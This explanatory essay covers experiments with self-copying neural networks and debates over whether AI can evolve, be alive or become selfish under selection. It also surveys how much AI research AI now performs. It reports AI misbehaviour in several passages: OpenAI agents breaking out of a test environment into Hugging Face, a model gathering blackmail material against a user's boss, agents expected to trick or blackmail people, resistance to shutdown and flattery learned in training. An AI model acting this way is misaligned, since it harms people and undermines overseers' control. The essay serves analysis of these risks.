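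Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model that Hintze used as a coding assistant, wrote the first genome, which is 1,791 characters long. Hintze followed it for three generations and sampled 20 offspring in each. Each time, 14 or 15 were exact copies, and the rest had fatal errors. One, for example, saved its network under the wrong file name, so the box couldn't find it.

To test whether offspring can inherit a mutation, Hintze added about a thousand characters of comments, which the computer ignores when it runs the program. One offspring had "evs." in place of "ever" in a comment. All 20 of its offspring had the same mistake, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those. The networks therefore met the first two conditions.

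Writing such a genome takes a capable model, but several different models can do it. Five of the nine flagship models Hintze tried wrote a working one, as did two of seven smaller models with downloadable weights. None of the eighteen models Hintze ran on local hardware succeeded.

The networks that these genomes build are language models only in a limited sense. They predict text, but their only training text is their own genome, and the network in the first experiment has about 1.2 million weights.

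### A population that got better at copying

The first genome already copied itself fairly well, so Hintze made a worse one that selection could improve. It contains 48 lines of simple arithmetic, called genes, which set the size of the network, how fast it learns and how long it trains. With its initial settings, the network learned so slowly that only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies.

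Hintze started a population of 100 of these and gave each the same compute budget, *B*. A network used part of it, *C*, for its own training, and producing each offspring took a fixed amount, *R*, so it had (*B* − *C*)/*R* offspring, rounded down. With a budget of 40 trillion operations, 15.6 trillion for training and 1 trillion per offspring, the ancestor had 24. The box then drew 100 of all the offspring at random for the next generation, without checking whether they worked. A network had more offspring if it used less compute for training, and more of them could reproduce if it copied accurately.

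Over 16 generations, copy fidelity (the share of offspring that are exact copies) rose from 5.5% to 92%. Two mutations account for the rise. Each deleted a line break, which disabled two genes by merging them into a single line that the program couldn't read. The first made the network slightly larger, and the second made it learn faster. All 88 working networks in the last generation had inherited both mutations, so the population also met the third condition.

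The experiment used a single population, and Hintze had made its ancestor bad at copying. It shows that selection works on these networks, but gives little evidence of how far selection could improve a network that already copies well. The population also came close to extinction, with only 7 to 12 of its 100 members able to reproduce in generations 1 to 3.

In an earlier population, Hintze chose parents according to how few resources their training used. A mutant that hardly trained at all took 99 of the 100 places, none of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out one generation later.

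### Adaptation and drift

To test whether evolution could improve performance at a task, and not only at copying, Hintze followed a single lineage whose genome also contained a strategy for a simple game. The player has to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. It has a blind spot, so it can't always tell them apart at a glance and has to remember what it saw.

The strategy was a row of 64 letters. The genome trained the network to make uncertain predictions for those letters in particular, so each offspring changed about four of them and usually left everything else intact. The ancestor handled 47.5% of the blocks correctly, and the best possible strategy without memory scores 77.5%. At step 107, after 75 minutes on one graphics processor, the lineage had a perfect score.

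The language model contributed little to the improvement, since an ordinary search program that mutated the same 64 letters improved about as fast. The box also scored 20 offspring at every step and continued with the best one that could reproduce, which is closer to breeding than to natural selection. Still, the lineage adapted to a task without losing the ability to copy itself.

Anything not under selection drifted, meaning that it changed at random. A short story in one genome's comments lost its title and shrank from 2,141 characters to 1,282. Another genome carried 100 facts, and its first network could answer questions about all of them. After 300 steps the lineage could answer 84, and the word "sport" in a question about Wimbledon had become "sporo". In the lineage that played the game, even the copying code drifted. One mutation doubled the resources needed to make a copy, and it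 stayed because Hintze was selecting only for the score.

Hintze selected the lineage with the story for accurate copying that used few resources, and the resources needed per copy fell more than 20,000-fold. The lineage also lost its attention layer, which relates each part of a text to the other parts. A network needs attention to handle language but not to recite one fixed text, so selection improved this replicator's copying by removing a component that it would need to work as a language model.

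### Populations that switched mutation off

Training a new network in every generation takes a lot of computation. Copying the parent's weights and changing a few at random would take much less, so Hintze tried this with the same game. The network output a program that copied and mutated the network's own weights. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations.

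The ancestor scored 50% on the game. The networks that could still reproduce improved to an average of only 57% to 60%, and no population came close to a perfect score. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out. The copying code took up most of the recited text, so most mutations that changed the text changed that code, and selection couldn't remove the broken networks fast enough.

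Twelve populations at that rate survived because an error turned mutation off. A change in the weights made the networks output the mutation instruction with a comment mark in the middle, so the computer ignored the rest of the line. Networks with this error produced identical, working offspring and soon replaced the others. The same two-character error spread in all twelve populations. Hintze then ran 80 more populations in which an offspring identical to its parent counted as a failure, and all 80 died out.

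Natural selection can eliminate mutation, even though a population that can't change will eventually fall behind one that can. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) found that programs in Avida adapted best over the long term with about 4.6 mutations per genome in each generation. They then let programs with that rate compete against otherwise identical programs that never mutated. In all 50 runs, the programs without mutation drove the others extinct in fewer than 40 generations. Harmful mutations hurt a lineage immediately, whereas helpful ones may come too late to save it.

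Organisms keep evolving because no cell copies its DNA perfectly. A computer copies perfectly by default, so an AI that spread by copying itself would tend to stop evolving.

There may be exceptions. Clune and colleagues also found that populations evolved close to the best mutation rate when they could reach an improvement without passing through harmful intermediate stages. Computer code fits that condition poorly, because almost any change breaks it. A replicator that mutated only in safer places, as the 64 letters did, might keep mutating for longer, and Hintze leaves open whether anyone could design one.

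### Teaching a real model's offspring

All these networks were tiny, so for the last experiment Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest real language models, with 0.6 billion weights. Its developers trained it on about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). No genome could hold that much text, and the model doesn't have a copy of it, so a child has to learn from its parent. The parent writes a large amount of text, and the child, which starts with random weights, trains to match the parent's probabilities for each next token. The child also trains on the genome from time to time. Qwen3-0.6B was too small to write a working genome, so Hintze first fine-tuned it (trained it further) to recite one.

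The child learned the genome quickly. After about 1 billion tokens, most of the genomes it recited worked. Its knowledge grew much more slowly. Hintze gave parent and child seven standard tests and calculated what share of the parent's margin over guessing the child had kept:

(child's score − chance) / (parent's score − chance)

If guessing scores 25%, the parent 55% and the child 35%, the child has kept a third of the parent's advantage over guessing. Children kept about that much on average after training on 2 billion tokens. The best-fitting curve levels off at 41%, but a straight line fits the data equally well, so it is unclear how much further training would help.

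Some of the loss comes with any training on a model's output, because a sample of text leaves out most of what is rare. If the parent mentions a fact in one out of a million documents, a child trained on 100,000 of them has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. If the child misses the fact, later generations can't learn it either. Hintze cites earlier studies in which models trained on the output of other models, generation after generation, first lost rare material and eventually collapsed. Nisioti and colleagues report that training on self-generated text has sometimes made models worse, and that mixing in real text can help. Qwen's child fits the pattern, since it kept more of the facts that its parent was most confident about. An agent with internet access could add real text for its offspring, but the more it added, the closer the method would come to ordinary training and its cost.

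Making the child with 2 billion tokens took about two days on an H200, a data-centre chip that costs $100 to $200 to rent for that long, or three days on a consumer graphics card. Hintze estimates that a child with 10 billion tokens would take 10 to 16 days, and that a generation of 100 such children would take about four and a half years on one consumer card. At that speed, 16 generations would take around 70 years.

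This rules the method out for a hobbyist, and for an escaped model that has to stay hidden. But a company could rent 100 H200s and produce a generation in ten days for $50,000 to $100,000, so price alone doesn't rule it out for small models. The loss of knowledge is a bigger obstacle. Hintze tested only one generation, but if every child kept a third of its parent's margin, a grandchild would keep a ninth and a great-grandchild less than 4%. Selection would have to make up for that loss before the lineage could improve.

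Capable models are also much larger. The smallest one that wrote a working genome has 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B, so training a child on the same amount of text would cost about 45 times as much. For now, trying to evolve capable models by teaching would be expensive and would make them worse.

### Whether the box and the designer do the work

In these experiments, the box runs the genome, supplies the programming language and prompts the network. This heavy dependence on the box is an obvious objection, but it doesn't rule out evolution. Viruses depend on the cells they infect, yet everyone agrees that they evolve. Flu viruses change enough that people need a new vaccine every year. Hintze's comparison with viruses is therefore more convincing here than as an argument about what is alive.

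Unlike a flu virus, which finds suitable cells wherever there are people, these networks can reproduce only in the box built for them at Hintze's request. That limit is only partly reassuring, because Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the box as well as the genomes, and a capable agent could presumably build such a box for its own offspring without being asked.

Another objection is that somebody designed the first ancestor. Hintze concedes this and leaves open how such a replicator could arise without a designer. A designed ancestor can still have descendants that evolve, as Tierra's did. The objection matters more for estimating how likely evolving language models are to appear by accident. The self-copying programs in the random soups fit into 64 bytes, and a working genome of 1,791 characters is far too long to arise by that kind of chance.

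A program that can copy itself won't necessarily evolve well. In *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators*, LaBar, Hintze and Adami (2015) studied self-copying programs that had formed by chance in Avida and found two classes, one of which was better at evolving more efficient replication. Hintze's first genome could barely evolve, because nearly every mutation in its code was fatal. Copying improved only in a version with 48 adjustable genes, and the game lineage needed extra code that directed mutations to the 64 letters. In both cases, evolution depended on the designer supplying the first copy and knowing where mutations would do little harm.

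### Copying and fine-tuning

Hintze didn't test the last way of reproducing in the table, in which a model copies its weights exactly and then fine-tunes the copy on a collection of texts. The offspring inherits both the weights and the texts, and the texts change from one generation to the next. This method would avoid the main problems of the others because the copy starts with everything its parent learned, fine-tuning takes far less computation than training from scratch, and the changing texts supply the variation that an exact copy lacks.

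Parts of this already exist. Researchers have built models that write their own fine-tuning data and have merged and mutated the weights of populations of models. But Hintze knows of no project in which models inherit a collection of texts, vary it and compete on the results.

Hintze calls this method "Lamarckian self-modification", after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives. On this view it isn't Darwinian evolution, and a lineage that reproduced this way wouldn't be alive under the Darwinian definition. That conclusion is doubtful, because the three conditions don't specify where the differences between offspring come from. If a fine-tuned model passes its changes on to its copies, and some changes lead to more copies than others, selection will act on them. Darwin also believed that organisms inherit some acquired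 traits. It is harder to predict whether such a lineage would keep adapting. A model that skipped the fine-tuning would copy itself faster and with less computation, and might take over just as the networks that skipped mutation did.

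## Deciding what would follow from calling AI alive

Suppose a company built a lineage of fine-tuned models that met all three Darwinian conditions, and biologists agreed to call it alive. It would not follow that the models had minds, wanted to survive or deserved protection, though many people would assume so.

An oak is alive without being intelligent or conscious, and a chess computer is intelligent about chess without being alive. There is no agreed example of something conscious that isn't alive, so people who suspect today's chatbots are conscious are in effect proposing the first one.

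Goals are harder to separate from life because "goal" has two meanings. It can mean any state that a thing's behaviour steers towards, in which case a guided missile has a goal without being alive. It can also mean an outcome that someone imagines and chooses, and a living bacterium has no goals of that kind.

Something has moral status if it matters for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. A course of antibiotics kills billions of bacteria, but hardly anyone thinks the patient has wronged them. A robot that could suffer would deserve decent treatment even if every biologist denied that it was alive.

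### The argument from natural selection

The label might still matter for safety, because living things evolve, and evolution tends to make them look after themselves. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applies this reasoning to AI. The argument of Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, has four steps:

1. AI systems differ from one another, new ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread more widely than others.
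2. Under these conditions natural selection operates, and competition between companies and between countries may make it the dominant force in AI development.
3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
4. So the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, even if many developers try to prevent it.

"Selfish" here describes behaviour that spreads a thing's own information at the expense of others, whatever its motives. A male lion often kills cubs that another male fathered, because their mother will then mate with him sooner. He knows nothing about genes, but a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon die out among lions.

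Hendrycks imagines some companies telling their AI agents never to break the law and others telling theirs not to get caught. An agent with the looser instruction has more options, so it will sometimes do better, and other companies will copy it. Or suppose a firm uses two systems, one easy to switch off and the other built into everything the firm does. When the firm cuts costs, it is more likely to keep the second, although nobody wanted an AI that was hard to remove.

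The first step requires only resemblance, a much weaker condition than the reproduction Hintze tested. Hendrycks considers it met when developers reuse an old model's design or data in a new one. Web browsers meet it too, since Microsoft gave up on Internet Explorer and built its successor on the technology behind Google's Chrome. Because the condition is so weak, the argument applies to today's AI but doesn't depend on AI being alive.

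Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) objected that such an extreme conclusion calls for a formal model, of the kind that evolutionary biologists and economists use all the time. Hendrycks does cite the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*W* + E(*w* × *d*)/*W*

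Here *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of successors a system has, *W* is the average of *w*, and *d* is how far the successors differ from the original. The covariance, Cov, is positive if systems with more of the trait have more successors, and E is an average over all systems. The first term measures selection, and the second measures changes between a system and its successors, such as those developers make by retraining.

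Suppose half of all AI assistants resist being switched off (*z* = 1) and half don't (*z* = 0). If each resistant assistant has three successors and each compliant one has one, the first term is +0.25, and the share of resistant assistants rises from 50% to 75%. If customers dislike resistant assistants and the numbers are reversed, the share falls to 25%. If resistant assistants have three times as many successors but retraining makes half of those successors compliant, the second term is −0.375, and the share falls to 37.5% even though selection favours resistance.

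Hendrycks's conditions hold in all of these cases, so they can't show on their own that selfish systems will spread. Whether such systems spread depends on who chooses the successors, what they choose them for and how well retraining works.

### Who does the selecting

At present, people do the selecting among AI systems. Companies decide which variants to develop further, and customers decide which products to pay for. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, compare this to domestication. They argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent planners direct more of it. Dog breeders may compete fiercely, but their competition produces gentle dogs if customers want them.

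Even in systems that seem to evolve by themselves, people usually set the criteria for selection, as breeders do. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents rewrite their own code, and those that score well are used to produce new agents. Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the programming tests that determine the scores.

There is some evidence that this domestication works. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reports in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning it more reliably tries to do the right thing by human standards. A model gains nothing from open disobedience if customers and developers both penalise it.

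But breeders can only select for traits they can see. People tend to reward answers that agree with them, so training can produce flattery that no developer asked for. Hendrycks predicted something similar, arguing that a model can spread by *appearing* useful. Flattery is not a bid for power, but it shows that selection by people can produce traits they don't want.

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who study evolution and AI, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. They think even breeding is risky because people breed AI for cleverness, rather than for something like milk, as with cows, and a cleverer AI is harder to control. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they add that developers test complex systems by watching their behaviour, and such tests can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure.

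Boudry answers that people have bred chess computers for strength for decades without making them any harder to control. That is true, but a chess computer can only choose moves, so it has no opportunity to escape. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had the skills and tools to do so. Pachocki writes that these agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but did other things that went against the spirit of their training. He adds that a model trained hard enough on very difficult tasks can learn to bend its well-behaved reasoning to fit the goal. In that case, the developers themselves are selecting for the wrong thing by rewarding results.

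Many people can also copy and modify models whose weights are public, and Müller and colleagues say this looks more like ecology than breeding. Boudry replies that it is still breeding even when thousands of people do it, and that their differing tastes make it less likely that all AI will evolve in one direction. Boudry is right that this isn't blind natural selection, but a criminal could still breed a model to evade security filters and harm people with it.

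The two sides agree about the worst case. If AI systems reproduced without human supervision, or "went feral", selection would favour those best at surviving and spreading. Boudry expects this to happen eventually, by accident or malice, but thinks the result would resemble the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software. Müller and colleagues want regulation in place before the outcome is known.

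So Hendrycks's second step is too strong for the main commercial models, because people still choose which ones have successors. His warning that selection can defeat a developer's intentions is sound, and applies most where the people choosing can't tell or don't care what they are getting.

### Self-maintenance, with and without intelligence

Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, thinks people who fear superintelligence should worry instead about agency, the capacity to make independent, self-interested decisions, which evolved long before intelligence did. Slime mould has solved a notoriously hard mathematical problem by changing shape in response to light. Bees can pass counting tests, apparently without any concept of number, by flying in patterns that simplify what they see. A machine that gathered its own energy and built its own replacements could spread like zebra mussels,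 an invasive shellfish, without being much more intelligent than they are.

Hossaini's other example of harm without intelligence is smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions of people. Smallpox is a virus, and Hossaini says that viruses aren't alive because they can't process energy outside a cell. By this definition, something can spread disastrously without being alive.

Hossaini proposes engineering standards that would stop autonomous machines from taking energy directly from their surroundings. These standards would prohibit a solar-powered weather station with a sophisticated controller but miss an agent that copied itself onto hacked servers, because it would use electricity that someone else pays for. A second proposal, to search computer networks for unexplained energy use, is more promising because a hidden copy would still need energy to run.

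Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, starts from similar biology and reaches a reassuring conclusion about present models. A living thing must keep rebuilding itself or die, so it has evolved preferences that help it survive. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. A language model has no such preferences. It would do nothing to prevent a power failure, because the data centre keeps the machines running. Heylighen expects models to be submissive rather than power-hungry because people select them for usefulness.

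Hossaini and Heylighen could both be right, because Hossaini worries about machines that nobody has built yet and Heylighen describes the ones we have. Heylighen also says that natural selection promotes selfishness. By the same reasoning, if models began to reproduce unsupervised, we would expect their descendants to acquire the drives that today's models lack.

A system might resist being switched off even if it had no survival instinct. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of this idea, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee still has a reason to avoid being switched off. Researchers call this *instrumental convergence* because many different goals would give a system the same reason to stay on and gain resources.

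Heylighen argues on computational grounds that a brilliant machine with one mad goal, such as turning the world into paperclips, couldn't work. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which makes 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible games. Nobody could check them all, and real life has far more possibilities than chess. In his view, any intelligent system therefore needs values to narrow down which possibilities to consider, and language models absorb theirs from human writing.

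The calculation is correct, but it doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Chess programs beat every grandmaster without checking 10⁸⁸ games, and nobody had to give them human values. An agent can do harm by taking one bad shortcut, without finding the best possible plan. Heylighen gives an example in which a model tries to save a user's job by finding material to blackmail the boss with. That model could harm the boss even though it wouldn't want anything for itself.

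### Needs and blame

Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, argue against describing AI as if it were alive. In their view, people's goals come from needing to eat, sleep and belong, whereas a model has no body, needs or stake in anything, and between prompts it is "just a static mathematical object". But because it talks like a person, people imagine that it has a mind, and a security failure starts to sound like the AI waking up.

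They also think such language lets companies off too lightly. In their account of the Hugging Face break-in, the models looked for security loopholes because that helped them solve a test, and they got out because OpenAI's test environment had a loophole too. Saying an "agent went rogue" blames the technology for an engineering failure.

Riemer and Peter are right that a model has no needs, at least of the kind that animals have. That is a good reason not to feel sorry for it, but it doesn't show that the model is safe, since the models that broke into Hugging Face had no such needs either. Riemer and Peter also write that machines do "exactly what we built them to do", and then that machines sometimes act in ways people forgot to prevent. These two claims seem to contradict each other.

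Pachocki's essay helps explain why the first statement is wrong. AI is "grown more than designed", he writes, because training repeats a simple step a vast number of times and produces a system that nobody can fully describe. OpenAI's large training runs are experiments, and the results sometimes surprise the people who run them. Because this process is so unlike the one that produced humans, we can't assume that AI follows human principles or extends them to new situations as a person would. Pachocki expects some agents to pursue their own objectives and to bargain with, trick or blackmail people to achieve them. OpenAI is also becoming less able to rely on a model's written reasoning to find out what the model is doing.

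His use of "alien" in the title is therefore a warning not to treat AI as a person, which is close to what Riemer and Peter want. They would presumably object to "mind", but all his reasons for caution would still hold without that word.

Responsibility for a thing doesn't depend on whether it is alive. An owner may have to pay if a dog bites a visitor, even though the dog acted on its own, and a manufacturer may have to pay if a car's brakes fail. OpenAI would be responsible for its test environment even if its models were alive. Pachocki, its chief scientist, asks for mandatory safety standards and says no laboratory has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, though he may seem to be making excuses in advance when he calls his company's product alien.

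### Alive without being a person

Brian J. A. Boyd takes the possibility of artificial life more seriously. He suggests in *AI Will Seem to Be Alive* (The New Atlantis, 2025) that AI could come to count as alive without being conscious or a person. His test, taken from Aristotle, is whether something can do well or badly as the kind of thing it is. This is why people can tell a scrawny puppy from a robust one, while it makes no sense to ask whether a lump of clay is wilting. A screwdriver can also be good or bad, but only for someone else's purposes.

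Boyd imagines self-copying robots on a mission to the asteroid belt. They manage their own supplies, leave some members behind to found new colonies, and after decades have evolved beyond anything their programmers expected. Such a colony could thrive or fail to thrive, as an ant colony can, and Boyd would take that as a sign of life. Current models don't pass this test. Damage to a model's weight file makes its answers worse, which is bad for its users but not in any obvious way bad for the model.

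Boyd argues in *We Must Steward, Not Subjugate Nor Worship AI*, published in The New Atlantis, that if people created artificial life, or a compelling imitation of it, they should look after it as stewards, without dominating or worshipping it. He compares this to taming wolves, except that one can befriend a dog. For now, he sees no moral difference between deleting an AI's code and deleting old videos to free up disk space. He would refuse to deal with humanlike androids and would want AI that is convenient to use without pretending to be a person.

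Boyd opposes domination mainly because of what it does to the owner. A child who smashes a doll because she can indulges an impulse she ought to learn to restrain. Thomas Jefferson wrote that the children of slaveowners learned tyranny by watching it, and Boyd fears that people who command lifelike machines will suffer a similar moral harm. He supports this with analogies rather than experiments, so it remains a guess about psychology. If he is right, the duty not to dominate applies to anything that seems alive enough, whether or not it is alive, since the doll isn't.

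A duty to the AI itself would depend mostly on whether it can feel. Heylighen says it can't. His better argument is that feelings register whether things are going well or badly for a body that has to maintain itself, and a model has no such body. He also argues that if a chatbot writes that a conversation makes it anxious and the user deletes the chat, no trace of the upset remains. This isn't convincing, because a patient suffers during a painful operation even if a drug later erases the memory of it.

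If that theory of consciousness is correct, being alive does bear on moral status, because an AI that maintained itself would meet a condition that current models do not. Other theories tie consciousness to a system's ability to monitor its own mental states, and on those theories, whether the system was alive would not matter.

### A working rule

Before basing a decision on whether an AI is "alive," one can replace the word with the property the decision depends on and check whether anything is missing.

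| Decision | What it depends on | Does "alive" change it? |
|---|---|---|
| What an agent may have access to | What it can do, and how reliably it keeps to its limits | No |
| How to deal with escaped copies | Whether they reproduce with inherited differences | Yes, in the Darwinian sense |
| Who pays for damage | Who built, ran and supervised the system | No |
| Whether it gets legal rights | What lawmakers want to achieve; companies have legal rights without being alive | No |
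| Whether deleting it wrongs it | Whether it can feel or has interests of its own | Only if feeling requires a self-maintaining body |
| How to treat lifelike machines | What the treatment does to people | No, seeming alive is enough |

Escaped copies are the clearest case in which calling AI alive matters. Exact copies never get better at avoiding deletion, but if copies vary and pass on their differences, the survivors of a clean-up may be the ones that the method can't catch, just as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria behind. Preventing escapes is then much more valuable than cleaning up after them. This is why Müller and colleagues want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under central human control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the Hungarian institute that announced their work, says this control has to be "absolute and complete".

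Even here, inspectors can test for the property directly. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, would have them ask of any AI system, "Can this system become a lineage?" They list five things to check:

- whether it can start new copies of itself
- whether its prompts, memories or code persist from one copy to the next
- whether it can change them
- whether anything rewards some variants over others
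- whether it has access to outside tools such as web browsers and rented computers

They would also require developers to record each system's ancestry, and would forbid any system from acquiring cloud computers or deploying itself without supervision.

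## Measuring how much of AI research is done by AI

Language models can have successors without copying themselves, because companies train new models to replace the old ones and increasingly use the old ones to help. If recursive self-improvement happens soon, it will probably happen this way, so it matters how much of the work AI now does. Companies have published shares ranging from 26% to more than 80%, because they count different things.

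### Six kinds of work

In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI drew up a list of more than sixty tasks that people do at leading AI companies. The standard database of American jobs was too vague for this. One of its tasks for computer researchers, "develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", covers nearly everything they do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) sorts the new tasks into six stages. The last column below draws on two company reports, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026).

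| Stage | Example | What agents do |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding | Choosing which problems to work on | Very little |
| Designing | Turning an idea into an experiment | Propose experiments on problems that people set |
| Building | Writing code and preparing data | Write most of the code |
| Running | Watching a training run for faults | A growing share |
| Analysing | Working out what a result means | A growing share, but people judge which results to pursue |
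| Communicating | Writing up findings | A growing share |

OpenAI sorted its agents' output by these stages. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the output. This is only limited evidence that agents do little of the planning. Choosing between two projects takes a sentence and carrying one out takes thousands of lines, so planning would make up little of the output even if agents did all of it. OpenAI's separate statement that people still set the research priorities is more informative.

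Epoch AI also rates each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task with little or no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large chunks of the task under close direction. At level 4, AI "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises.

Anthropic has since applied this scale to its own work. According to 杨 in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*, Anthropic's model Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work had reached level 3 or higher, and none had reached level 5. The article describes the 26% in one place as a share of Anthropic's AI research and development, and in another as a share of the work that Claude takes part in. If the second description is right and Claude took part in only half of the work, it would have led about 13% of the total.

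The rise over six months is steep on either reading. But Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective", and raters could easily disagree about whether an AI did large chunks of a task or most of it. The list also describes how people do research now. AI systems might not need to write memos to one another, for example, so they could take over AI research without doing everything on the list.

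### Counting code and running time

Code is easy to count. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, the shared code behind its software. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have also cited 90% or more, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is conservative because the company can't trace everything Claude writes and some of the remaining lines come from other programs.

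The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much of the work AI does. If an engineer spends a morning finding out why a training run keeps failing, then asks Claude for a fifty-line fix, Claude has written all of the code but done perhaps a tenth of the job.

Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". One reason is that people use AI for less valuable work than they would do by hand. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic is unlikely to have paid an engineer to spend four years on those errors, so the fixes were probably worth less than four years of an engineer's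 time.

OpenAI counts running time instead. In mid-August its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, whereas before June they had run for less time than people worked. That is 24.8 hours of running time per human workday, added up over agents working in parallel, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. The figure could be misleading in either direction, because an agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds a full workday to the total, while one that does a day's work in ten minutes adds almost nothing.

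OpenAI has some humbler evidence that I find more persuasive than the running time.

Posts in one of OpenAI's main technical support channels have fallen, and one team stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments because so few came. The obvious explanation is that agents now answer those questions, though answering them is a small part of research. Researchers who run experiments also ran more per person in August than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI had much more compute by then.

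### From code to finished software

Companies that make ordinary software offer better evidence of what the extra code is worth. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of one company told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues can review before it is merged, or accepted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers. By April 2026 their average had risen from 21.2 merged pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

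To estimate how much of this came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. They estimated an increase of about 1.5 times. The rest of the rise occurred among all developers at the same time, and the researchers can't tell from the data whether AI caused it. Developers don't seem to have inflated their output by splitting work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

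Each reviewer also had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but slower damage could take years to appear.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the extra work further by studying more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The increases below are for developers who had adopted all three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

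| What the researchers counted | Level after adopting AI, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A 180% increase in commits led to only 30% more releases. The study also covered four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps had generally risen but total use of new apps had not.

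If seventeen times as many lines of code can come with 1.3 times as many releases, we can infer little from Anthropic's eightfold increase in code about how much faster its research is going. But the comparison may understate how much AI research gains from extra code, because code for an experiment only has to run the experiment. Nobody has to release it or persuade customers to use it.

### Asking the staff

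One can also ask researchers how much AI helps them. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams about Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. Their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with it as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway.

Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because developers tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 trial by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

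It is also unclear what "four times as much" means, as Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out. A researcher who used to run one important experiment a week might now run that experiment and three marginal ones, which quadruples the number of experiments but hardly speeds up the research.

METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and how it framed its questions. METR recommends that future surveys carefully define the quantity they measure and ask managers or people who study productivity rather than individual researchers.

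### Giving models a research task

Tests avoid the problem of self-assessment. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

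The 52-fold speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster. The comparison between models is fairer because both models started from the same code, and Mythos Preview's version ran about 17 times faster than Opus 4's. But the task suits AI unusually well because the goal is a single number and the model can check its progress by running the code.

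A more open-ended experiment tested whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment themselves, so people had handed over much of the design stage as well as the building. But people had still chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

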